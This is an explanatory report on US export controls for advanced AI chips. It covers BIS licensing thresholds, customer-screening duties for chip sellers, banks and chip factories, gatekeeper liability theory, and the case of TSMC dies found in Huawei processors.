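# Customer Screening by Chip Sellers and Cloud Providers under United States Export Controls

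## What it means to enlist private firms in enforcing export law

United States export controls govern which goods, software and technology may leave the country, where they may go and who may have them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since 2022 BIS has used the EAR to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence away from China and some other countries. It relies on the companies that make, sell and rent out the chips to find out who their customers are, what the customers want the chips for and where the chips will end up. BIS does not inspect every sale, but it can penalize a company that ships when it should have refused. Compliance officers call this inquiry a know-your-customer check, a term also used in banking,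 where the law requires much more extensive checks.

### Who decides that a sale needs a license

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction that the EAR otherwise forbid. The transaction may be an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer, in which the goods stay in one foreign country but pass to a new user or use. The EAR also cover many goods that have never been in the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan falls under the EAR if it is the product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Without these rules, the chip controls would not cover most of the chips they target, because American companies design the leading AI chips but a Taiwanese company makes them.

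BIS announces in advance how it will treat license applications. Under a presumption of approval, an applicant can expect approval unless there is a problem, while a presumption of denial means the applicant can expect a refusal. For some goods and destinations, BIS decides case by case. The agency also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties. Exports to them require a license, which BIS usually refuses.

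The licensing process starts only after the seller recognizes that a sale needs a license. The seller works out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. If the answers don't trigger a license requirement, the seller ships the item without prior review by BIS.

Suppose a dealer in California has an order for fifty AI servers to be delivered in Tokyo. The sale needs no license if the buyer is a Japanese university, but it does if the buyer is the Tokyo subsidiary of a company in Beijing. If the buyer is a trading firm that plans to send the servers on to Shenzhen, the sale is the first step in a diversion, meaning that goods are sent to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or allowed. The purchase order could look the same in all three cases. A rule that depends on destination has no effect until somebody finds out the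 destination, and the seller is usually the only party able to try to find it out before shipment.

### The chips under control

The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. On October 7, 2022, BIS turned the restrictions into a general rule by creating two new classifications, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and requiring a license to send items in either class to China or Macau. BIS cited military concerns, saying that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons of mass destruction, speed up battlefield decisions and support surveillance.

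A year later the agency rewrote the limits. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the chips above them, as it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that mostly took effect on November 17, 2023. The new limits rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

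TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts each of these calculations as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, so a chip that handles longer numbers at the same speed has a higher TPP. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results are added together.

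If the rule used TPP alone, buyers could get around it by wiring together a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. BIS uses both measures to sort data center chips into an upper and a lower tier.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
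| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data center chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls in the upper tier if it has 250 square millimeters of silicon, which gives it a density of 6.4. With 400 square millimeters its density is 4 and it falls in the lower tier, and with 800 it is in neither. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800, so most gaming hardware is not covered. For lower-tier chips, BIS also let sellers notify it of a shipment to China and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a license. From here on, "advanced AI chip" means a chip above these limits or a server that contains one.

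The rules on selling chips to China have kept changing. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip, which the company had been selling in China, now needed a license. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The Korea Times, citing congressional records, reports that American chipmakers have since won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 of their less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The Pentagon has identified some of those buyers as having ties to the Chinese military. For some chips, then, the country of destination alone no longer determines whether a sale is allowed, and the buyer's identity matters more.

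### The headquarters test

The 2022 rule restricted chip exports to China and Macau, so Chinese companies could avoid it by using the chips elsewhere. BIS cited credible public reports of Chinese firms that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and used them in data centers outside China.

The 2023 rule addressed this in two ways. It extended the license requirement to other countries that BIS groups together over national security or missile concerns, except close partners. Applications for most buyers there get a presumption of approval, because BIS's concern is that the chips might be sent on to China. The rule also began treating a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. The same test applies to Macau and to every other country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which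 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data center company in Frankfurt with a parent in Beijing therefore needs a license for chips that a German-owned company there can buy without one.

For buyers in countries with no license requirement of their own, the test applies only when the seller has "knowledge" of the ownership, which includes awareness of a high probability. Ownership can be much harder to establish than an address, which is on the order form. An ultimate parent may sit behind several layers of holding companies in places that do not publish company ownership, and the buyers with the most to hide have the most reason to add layers. BIS was targeting Chinese-owned cloud providers abroad that let their parents go on training AI models. The test covers these providers on paper, but its effect in practice depends on how thoroughly the seller investigates their ownership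 and how much information there is to find.

### From the designer to the cloud customer

Many parties handle an AI chip, and no company knows who all of them are. The first is the designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, which knows exactly what the chip can do and therefore whether it exceeds the TPP threshold. The designer also knows its direct customers, but most of these are businesses that build the chip into other products and resell it. It learns about later buyers largely through what those businesses choose to pass on.

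The factory makes the chip from the designer's plans. For advanced AI chips this is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. Separate firms may then package and test the chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats both kinds of company as links where screening can happen. A factory can tell a great deal about the chip, such as roughly how many transistors it has and whether it works with high-bandwidth memory, but much less about the people who will use it. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that the company's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products and for what. TSMC has an interest in saying this, since it prepares investors for violations and blames them on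 the structure of the supply chain. But Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) points out that the warning came months after TSMC silicon reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

Next comes the server maker, a company such as Supermicro or Dell that builds chips into servers and sells the servers. It sees the configuration, the quantity, the paying party and the delivery address, and it may hear from the customer again when something breaks. Often it sells through a distributor, and then the distributor is the one who meets the buyer. A distributor can visit an office, ask for corporate records and notice that a firm founded last spring wants several million dollars' worth of hardware. It has no natural view of what happens after the truck leaves. Nor does anyone further up the chain, unless the contract gives them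 a right to come and look or the machine itself can report where it is. (Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that it would require some data centers abroad to run a tool that does the latter.)

The data center operator can count the servers in its building and knows who pays for the space and power. In many cases it is the end user that the seller declared, the party that finally receives and uses the goods. But the operator may rent out the computing power, and the customer then uses the chips remotely without receiving any. A cloud provider knows the customer's account, payments and volume of use. It may not know who is behind the account or what the customer is computing, and the customer may be reselling the capacity.

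Firms at one end of the supply chain therefore know the most about the chip, while firms at the other end know the most about the user. BIS has tried to get firms to share some of this information. Since 2023, exporters have had to put an advanced AI chip's classification on the commercial invoice so that a foreign recipient knows the item is controlled. BIS also offers a model certificate that companies can pass up or down the chain to state whether a product falls under the EAR. These documents help honest recipients follow the rules but do little to stop dishonest ones, who can discard an invoice or sign a false certificate.

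### Deputization

A government deputizes private firms when it makes them detect and block violations by their customers and penalizes them if they fail to. The practice is common, and export control is one instance. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes American agencies requiring Facebook to monitor the privacy practices of app developers, Citibank to audit call centers for deceptive selling, and Exxon to review the environmental standards of offshore platforms. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) reports that large firms become liable themselves when they fail to enforce the law against others.

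*The New Gatekeepers* emphasizes who pays whom. A company pays its own auditor and can hire another if it dislikes the result. Citibank pays the call center, so it can exert pressure by threatening to stop doing business. Chip sellers fit neither pattern neatly. Like an auditor's client, the customer pays the seller and can try another dealer after a refusal. But very few companies design the best AI chips, and if every dealer refused, the customer would have no good alternative.

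The standard account of when deputization makes sense comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit or profit from a wrong but could have prevented it. He gave the name gatekeeper liability to the case where a private party can disrupt the wrong by withholding its cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability appropriate:

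1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

AI chips meet the first condition fairly easily. The people who order a diversion may live in China and buy through a company in a third country, and American courts can do little to them while they remain abroad.

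The second also looks sound. A seller earns money on a diverted chip just as on any other, and demand from China is large. NVIDIA (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20 chips in a single quarter before that April's license requirement, and being unable to ship another $2.5 billion. These figures give an idea of how much revenue a seller gives up by refusing Chinese business, though they are not evidence of diversion, because the sales were lawful. Sellers also have a reason to refuse, since a company caught supplying the Chinese military would face trouble in Washington and bad press. That risk is unlikely to deter sellers on its own, especially small resellers.

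The third condition is the most doubtful. A refusal stops a diversion only if the buyer cannot get the same server from another dealer or come back under another name. The diversion cases are the best evidence of whether sellers can meet that standard.

Companies complained early about the burden of compliance. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing legitimate trade. BIS denied that the rule was so complex, but it simplified the chip calculation and added guidance. Over-compliance can harm innocent third parties when gatekeepers grow wary of everyone, a burden that Kraakman counted separately. For example, dealers may decide that selling to a new data center company in Malaysia is not worth the risk, even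 if the company has no Chinese connection.

Kraakman's conditions do not include a comparison with other ways of deterring wrongdoing. A later critique, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where, together with direct punishment of individuals and firms, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. For chips, the alternatives would include more BIS officers abroad or hardware that reports its own location. These measures can be combined, but a case for making dealers screen customers has to consider what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

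Any law that punishes companies for what they know also gives them some reason to know less, and BIS expressly warns exporters against avoiding bad news about a customer. Zittrain illustrates this incentive with two cases from the early internet. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it considered the company a passive conduit. In 1995 another court gave CompuServe's rival Prodigy the heavier responsibility of a publisher because Prodigy tried to screen what its users posted. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might then prefer to become more passive.

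### What a bank must do

Anti-money-laundering law is the fullest form of deputization in the United States. It grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and under it a bank has six main duties:

1. Identify each customer and check the identity, and find out which people own or control a customer that is a company.
2. Monitor the account for as long as it is open, comparing what the customer does with what the bank would expect.
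3. Report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. The law protects the bank from a customer's lawsuit over the report and forbids it to tip the customer off.
4. Run a compliance program, with written procedures, an officer in charge, training for staff and independent testing.
5. Submit to examination by government supervisors, who come on a regular schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem.
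6. Answer for failures. Regulators can penalize a bank for a weak program even where they cannot trace a particular crime to the weakness.

These duties combine three roles that Kraakman named, as Zittrain recounts. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test. A chaperone uses a long relationship with a client to watch and influence what the client does. A bank has to play all three roles at once, and examiners check that it does.

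The general export rules require less of sellers than banking law requires of banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance* calls industry a "front line of defense", but it says exporters have no affirmative duty to verify what a customer tells them unless a specific rule requires it or a red flag appears. A red flag is an abnormal fact about the transaction that the seller must explain before going ahead. A bank, by contrast, must establish who its customer is even if nothing looks unusual. The guidance invites exporters to send in confidential tips but does not require them to report, and those who do lack the legal protection that banks have. The general rules also do not require an ordinary exporter to monitor goods after delivery, maintain a compliance program or undergo scheduled examinations. Exporters, like banks, can be held liable for failures, but an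 exporter's liability usually depends on what it knew or had reason to suspect.

BIS has since written rules for particular parts of the AI chip trade that borrow more from the banking list. It wrote them for chip factories, for data centers that want approval in advance, and, in November 2026, for operators abroad whose customers use the chips remotely. Each rule includes only some of the six duties, and the discussion below compares each with the full list.

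## The red-flag rules for sellers of AI chips

An ordinary dealer in AI servers works under rules that BIS wrote for all exporters. These rules consist of a definition of knowledge, a six-step guide to handling suspicious orders, and a broad ban on dealing in goods tied to a violation. BIS has since added red flags specific to chips, and in 2025 it published guidance on the diversion of AI chips. It has not changed the definition of knowledge, and most of a seller's legal risk depends on that definition.

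### What counts as knowledge

A dealer who ships an advanced AI chip directly to Shanghai without a license breaks the rules regardless of what the dealer believed. The first of the ten prohibitions in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* depends only on the item and its destination country. The seller's liability is harder to establish when chips are diverted. If a dealer ships servers to Kuala Lumpur and someone there sends them on to China, that person makes the unlawful shipment. Whether the dealer is also liable depends mainly on what the dealer knew.

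Under the EAR, a person knows of a circumstance if they are sure that it exists or is substantially certain to occur. They also know of it if they are aware of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The same definition covers related phrases such as "reason to know". According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate enforcement, the high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996. American foreign-bribery law has applied it since 1988 to companies whose agents pay bribes for them. A company that sells through a reseller, like one that works through an agent, can avoid learning of the third party's wrongdoing.

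BIS has never said what percentage counts as a "high probability." In 2004 it proposed dropping the phrase and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but today's definition still has the old wording. On its face, that wording is more lenient toward careless sellers. A seller who honestly failed to notice that a delivery address was a law office lacked the awareness the definition requires, even if a reasonable person might have noticed, unless BIS can show that the seller deliberately avoided looking.

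### The six steps

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how sellers should act under this standard. It is guidance that "does not change or interpret the EAR", so skipping one of its steps is not in itself a violation.

A seller begins by looking for red flags. The Supplement lists 29 of them as illustrations. The older ones would fit almost any trade: a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer offers cash for something that buyers normally finance, or a freight forwarder appears as the final destination. Several of the newer ones bear directly on AI hardware. One arises when the seller cannot tell who will finally own or use the goods, and BIS applies it particularly to advanced computing items, because sellers of such items would typically know. Another arises when a new customer's senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Others concern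 goods already delivered, such as a request to repair a machine whose owner probably never got the license it needed. (One red flag, about cloud providers that help train powerful AI models, has lost its footing. It refers to a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and BIS removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).)

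A seller may rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case it must inquire about the end use, the end user or the destination. The duty covers only red flags in information "that comes to your firm", so a seller does not have to look for them.

A seller could abuse that limit by making sure it receives no information. BIS therefore tells firms not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff ask customers not to discuss where the product is going. Such a policy does not protect the firm from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

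The law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so a company may "know" something that only one salesperson has heard. BIS wants firms to have procedures for passing such facts to senior officials who can evaluate them, and it warns that a firm without these procedures may appear to have deliberately avoided learning the facts.

After the inquiry, the seller reassesses what it has learned. If the customer's answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not and the seller ships anyway, it runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'" that makes the sale a violation. The guidance can therefore have legal consequences even though it is nonbinding. BIS or a prosecutor would still have to prove that the seller knew about a diversion, and an unexplained red flag is not proof. But the seller's own file would show that it saw the problem, asked about it, got no good answer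 and shipped. That is close to conscious disregard, and the definition allows knowledge to be inferred from conscious disregard.

A seller that still has doubts at the last step can either drop the sale or submit all the facts to BIS, normally in a license application, and wait.

### General Prohibition 10

Knowledge matters in several parts of the EAR, and the broadest of these provisions is General Prohibition 10. A person who knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with any item subject to the EAR may not sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" that item. BIS allows no license exceptions to this prohibition.

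Because the prohibition covers violations that have already occurred, a server maker's legal risk continues after the sale. Suppose a customer in Thailand sends its servers to Shenzhen and then asks the maker for replacement parts. If the maker knows where the servers are, supplying the parts is a new violation, even if the original sale was innocent. Support staff may matter as much to compliance as sales staff, and many firms keep the two separate.

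BIS reads General Prohibition 10 broadly. On May 13, 2025, it warned that using certain advanced chips made by Chinese companies, including Huawei's Ascend 910 series, could breach the prohibition anywhere in the world. Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm, explains the reasoning. American technology probably went into the chips' design or production, so there was "a high probability" that somebody had needed a license. Anyone who uses the chips without checking whether BIS granted one therefore risks being treated as having known of a violation. Because BIS itself announced the high probability, later users will find it harder to plead ignorance.

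### Banks

General Prohibition 10 has long covered financing, but for years banks paid more attention to economic sanctions than to export controls. That began to change with BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 9, 2024). Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal indication that BIS could act against banks directly for breaking export rules. The guidance also applies to foreign banks.

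BIS accepted that banks usually know less about the goods than exporters do, so it does not generally expect them to examine each payment for red flags before processing it. It recommends that banks check customers against government lists when they open an account and regularly afterward, and that they review past payments for red flags. A red flag found after a payment can give the bank knowledge for the next transaction with the same parties. For cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, BIS also recommends checking the parties in real time against a narrower set of lists covering the most dangerous buyers.

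BIS named four red flags that may each be enough to show a high probability of evasion:

- A customer refuses to give details about end users, end uses or company ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
- A party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS has identified as high-risk.
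- A payment due to come from a country of concern switches at the last minute to another country or company.

A bank that cannot resolve one of these should stop dealing with the parties concerned or risk liability under General Prohibition 10.

The Treasury expects banks to include possible export violations in the suspicious-transaction reports they already file. After a report, BIS may send the bank further information that gives it knowledge of a violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing the goods, if necessary by dropping the customer. The government could therefore learn of an order for AI servers from the buyer's bank even if none of the dealers who turned the buyer away reported it.

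### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

The general red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, were of limited use to sellers of AI servers because the buyers who worry BIS say they run data centers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on May 13, added eleven red flags based on diversion schemes the agency had identified.

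Two of the red flags concern the customer's history. One applies if the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and the other if it did receive some but its orders rose significantly afterward. The reasoning is that Chinese buyers had to find indirect routes once they could no longer buy the chips directly. But worldwide demand for AI chips also began rising sharply in late 2022, so together the two red flags also describe most honest buyers.

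Other red flags concern addresses and online presence. The buyer may give only a residential address for a quantity of chips that no individual would use. It may have little or no presence online, or an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language. Its address may match or resemble that of a party on a government blacklist. The supposed end user may turn out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, and the consignee may be a mail center or a freight forwarder with no use for large numbers of chips. BIS also lists a purchaser's address in a country to which exports already require a license, though this is mainly a reason to apply for the license.

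The remaining three red flags consist of missing answers:

- The seller does not know where the servers will be installed, or cannot establish whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another Country Group D:5 country.
- The data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A customer that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

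In practice a seller learns these things only by asking. In the general guidance the duty to inquire follows from a red flag, whereas here the lack of an answer is the red flag, so a prudent seller has to put the questions to everyone. BIS enlarged what it expects of sellers without amending the rule that they need not verify a customer's statements when nothing looks wrong. (The November 2026 rule on remote access went further and presumes knowledge when a foreign data center will not answer.)

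BIS also recommended a set of checks, above all for new customers and for cloud providers outside a group of close partner countries. The seller should look up when the customer was incorporated, trace its ownership and check whether the order fits its business. It should warn the customer that the EAR apply and get a signed certification that names the end user and the end use. The data center should state in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user has permission to operate there. BIS calls it best practice for the seller to visit the site or use an independent auditor. It also suggests collecting a new customer's business license and asking whether the customer plans to use, stock, resell or rent out the hardware. A customer's refusal to attest to any of this may also be a red flag.

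Data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers "merit additional scrutiny", because they could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts is enough for about a thousand such servers, before any allowance for cooling. Smaller sites can also be used for smuggling. A few hundred diverted servers would draw less than 10 megawatts, and a smuggler who only needs a plausible delivery address does not need the power.

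These are recommendations, and a seller doesn't break the law merely by omitting one. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* interprets the guidance, together with two other documents issued the same day, as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks by threatening more enforcement. The day before, BIS had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. For the time being, export controls therefore depended more on screening by companies.

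### Ownership, and a rule on hold

The May 2025 guidance tells sellers to trace ownership but does not specify how large a stake matters. Until that September, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not extend to its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed those too, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS listed that firm. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The Treasury has long used the same threshold in its financial sanctions.

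The rule combines listed parties' stakes in a company, whether held directly or through intermediate companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a firm that falls under the rule because one listed party owns 30 percent and another owns 20 percent. The test measures only ownership, so a listed party that holds 49 percent of a company and controls it through its board does not trigger the rule. BIS tried to address this gap by making a significant minority stake or overlapping board members a red flag that calls for further checks.

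The rule also added the last of the 29 red flags in Supplement No. 3. A seller that knows a listed party owns part of a customer has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage". If it cannot, it must get whatever license the owner would need, unless an exception applies. Liability is strict, so a seller could break the rule without knowing it, and knowledge would affect only the penalty (Abdelhady, 2025, *New BIS “Affiliates Rule”*). For ownership, BIS abandoned the approach of the general guidance, which lets a seller believe the customer until something looks wrong.

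As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in force. It took effect on September 29, 2025, and BIS suspended it for a year from November 10 as part of a trade truce with China. On November 9, 2026, the agency extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule's text is unchanged, and it will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Crowell & Moring also advises that the duty to determine ownership percentages continues during the suspension. The regulation suggests otherwise, because a note in Supplement No. 3 marks that red flag as suspended, and the firm itself reports that the extension amends the same part of the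 EAR.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods because the headquarters test already covers a customer whose ultimate parent is in China. But the test does not cover the firm in the 30-and-20 example if that firm is based in Singapore and has no Chinese parent.

### An invented order

Suppose that in October 2026 a year-old company in Kuala Lumpur asks an American dealer for 2,000 servers, each with eight H100 chips. The company says it will offer "cloud services" but does not name a data center.

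At the time, BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for Malaysia as a destination, so the dealer had to decide whether to make the sale. The customer has almost no business background, and it cannot have bought AI chips before October 2022 because it did not exist then. No one knows where the servers will go, no data center has confirmed that it can run them, and the customer has not said who will rent them. These are clear red flags, so the dealer has a duty to inquire.

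The dealer can check whether the buyer has somewhere to run an order this large. Two thousand such servers need about 20 megawatts, twice the level at which BIS wants extra scrutiny. A building with that much spare power is hard to invent, and its operator will usually know whether a tenant has signed for it. The dealer asks for the site, the lease, the business license, the owners up to the ultimate parent, and a certification of who will use the machines.

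The dealer also has to resist the temptations that BIS describes. A sales manager who tells the team to "keep the paperwork simple" until the quarter closes is encouraging self-blinding. If the buyer tells a salesperson that an engineer from Shenzhen will inspect the servers before shipment, the company may legally be considered to know this, even if its compliance office doesn't.

The customer might reply in one of two ways. In the first, it produces a lease for 25 megawatts at a site near Johor. The operator confirms the lease when the dealer calls a number it found independently, an auditor visits, and the owners turn out to be a Malaysian property group and an American fund. The company is still young, but there is now an ordinary explanation for that. If the customer also gives a credible account of who will rent the servers, the dealer may ship. If the documents later proved to be expert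 forgeries, the dealer would have a good argument that it never knew of a high probability of diversion.

In the other, the lease is genuine but covers only 3 megawatts, enough for about 300 servers. When the dealer asks about the other 1,700, the customer says that a second site is "under negotiation" and offers to pay in full at once. This answer gives the dealer more reason for suspicion, and it should refuse the order or take the facts to BIS. If it ships the servers and they turn up in China, the lease in its own files will be evidence against it.

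If the dealer refuses, the customer can approach another dealer the next day and mention only the 300 servers, or bring a better lease. The general rules do not require the first dealer to warn anyone.

Holland & Knight reports that since November 19, 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil have needed a license, with an exception for certain buyers tied to the United States. If the same Kuala Lumpur order arrived in December 2026, BIS would see it before it shipped, though it would still rely heavily on what the dealer had found out. The November rule also sets a worldwide limit on the computing power that a data center may offer to Chinese-headquartered companies before sales to it need a license. According to the figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 95 servers of this type are enough to exceed that limit, and the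 order is for 21 times as many.

### What the general rules leave out

A seller does not violate the general export rules merely by lacking a compliance program, but the rules come closer to requiring one than to imposing any of the other banking duties they omit. BIS calls clear policies and effective procedures important and warns that lacking them could count as self-blinding, which gives firms good reason to have them.

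Supplement No. 3 has no provision for examinations. BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement, deals with violations, sanctions and disclosure but sets no schedule of inspections. Sellers must keep records, and failing to keep them is an offense, but BIS ordinarily has no reason to read a dealer's customer files until something has gone wrong.

Under Part 764, a person who learns that a violation has occurred or may occur "may notify" BIS but is not required to. BIS "strongly encourages" companies to disclose their own violations. It reduces penalties for those that do, and it treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Neither policy gives a dealer a reason to report a customer it has turned away, because the dealer has no violation of its own to disclose.

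The one duty to report applies to anyone who has made a statement to BIS, for example about the end user in a license application. They must tell the agency in writing when a material fact changes. The duty applies once they have information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know of the change, which is a stricter test than the general definition of knowledge. A seller with a license for a site in Johor must therefore tell BIS if it hears that the servers have moved. BIS now requires licenses for more of Southeast Asia, so this duty should cover more sales than before.

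### Is the standard too vague?

The main argument for a flexible standard is that smugglers can plan around a fixed one. If BIS published a list of checks and promised safety to any seller who completed it, smugglers would prepare exactly the documents required, and a seller could accept them without thinking further. The 50 percent test has this weakness. It is far easier to apply than "high probability", but a listed company can escape it by selling a 1 percent stake to a friend. To catch such cases, BIS had to add a vague red flag for ownership below 50 percent.

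Flexibility also lets sellers match their checks to the sale. A dealer should not need an auditor to sell one workstation to a university in Osaka. Hughes Hubbard, writing about the guidance to banks, argues that the high-probability standard lets companies design checks around their own risks. BIS can also add a red flag much faster than it can issue a binding rule.

Honest sellers can still fairly complain that the guidance explains when to start asking questions but gives very little indication of when they may stop. Hughes Hubbard calls the extent of due diligence an "inherently subjective" judgment that a company must be ready to defend later, when the outcome of the sale is known. The guidance to banks is similarly vague, calling for checks on their customers' customers "where appropriate" without specifying when that is. A large server maker can pay lawyers to document such judgments,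 but a small reseller may resort to blanket refusals, or ask for a certificate and hope that is enough. Dishonest resellers avoid almost all of this burden because they don't intend to ask questions.

The red-flag rules are hardest to apply to real data centers with real tenants whose owner is hidden behind a company in a jurisdiction that publishes nothing. An honest dealer needs no more guidance to see what is wrong with the 3-megawatt lease in the invented order, but in these cases the seller may never be able to fully explain the red flag. BIS advises the seller to refuse or apply for a license, which is safe for the seller but possibly wrong about the customer. BIS could meet part of the complaint about vagueness without writing a checklist, by indicating which red flags matter most. It told banks which four red flags might be enough by themselves to show knowledge, but it gave chip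 sellers eleven in no order of importance, listing a customer who is new to AI chips alongside one who won't say where the servers are going.

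## Chip factories as screeners: the January 2025 rule

BIS gives chip factories much more exact instructions than it gives dealers. A factory or chip-packaging company must treat nearly every modern processor it ships as a controlled AI chip unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. BIS issued this rule in January 2025, a few months after a research firm reported finding a TSMC part inside a Huawei AI processor.

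### The part in the Huawei processor

TSMC openly made the main die of Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI processor, from 2019 to September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. In 2020 the United States blocked Huawei from getting chips made with American technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, according to Fortune (2024).

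In the fall of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a later model, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to two unnamed people familiar with the US investigation cited by The Japan Times (2025). In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of the seven-nanometer generation or newer that could be used for AI. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reports.

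TSMC denies delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020, and Huawei has denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei and gave TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The statements by TSMC and Sophgo are compatible with what TechInsights found, because taking a processor apart can show who made the die but not how Huawei got it. TSMC may have delivered only to Sophgo, and the dies could have reached Huawei through another company.

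In October 2025 TechInsights also reported TSMC-made dies in several samples of the 910C, the model after the 910B, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware had earlier attributed the main dies of both models to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker.

Estimates of the quantity come from outside the companies. Heise online reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number of matching chips at nearly three million. Tom's Hardware instead reports two million, acquired through shell companies.

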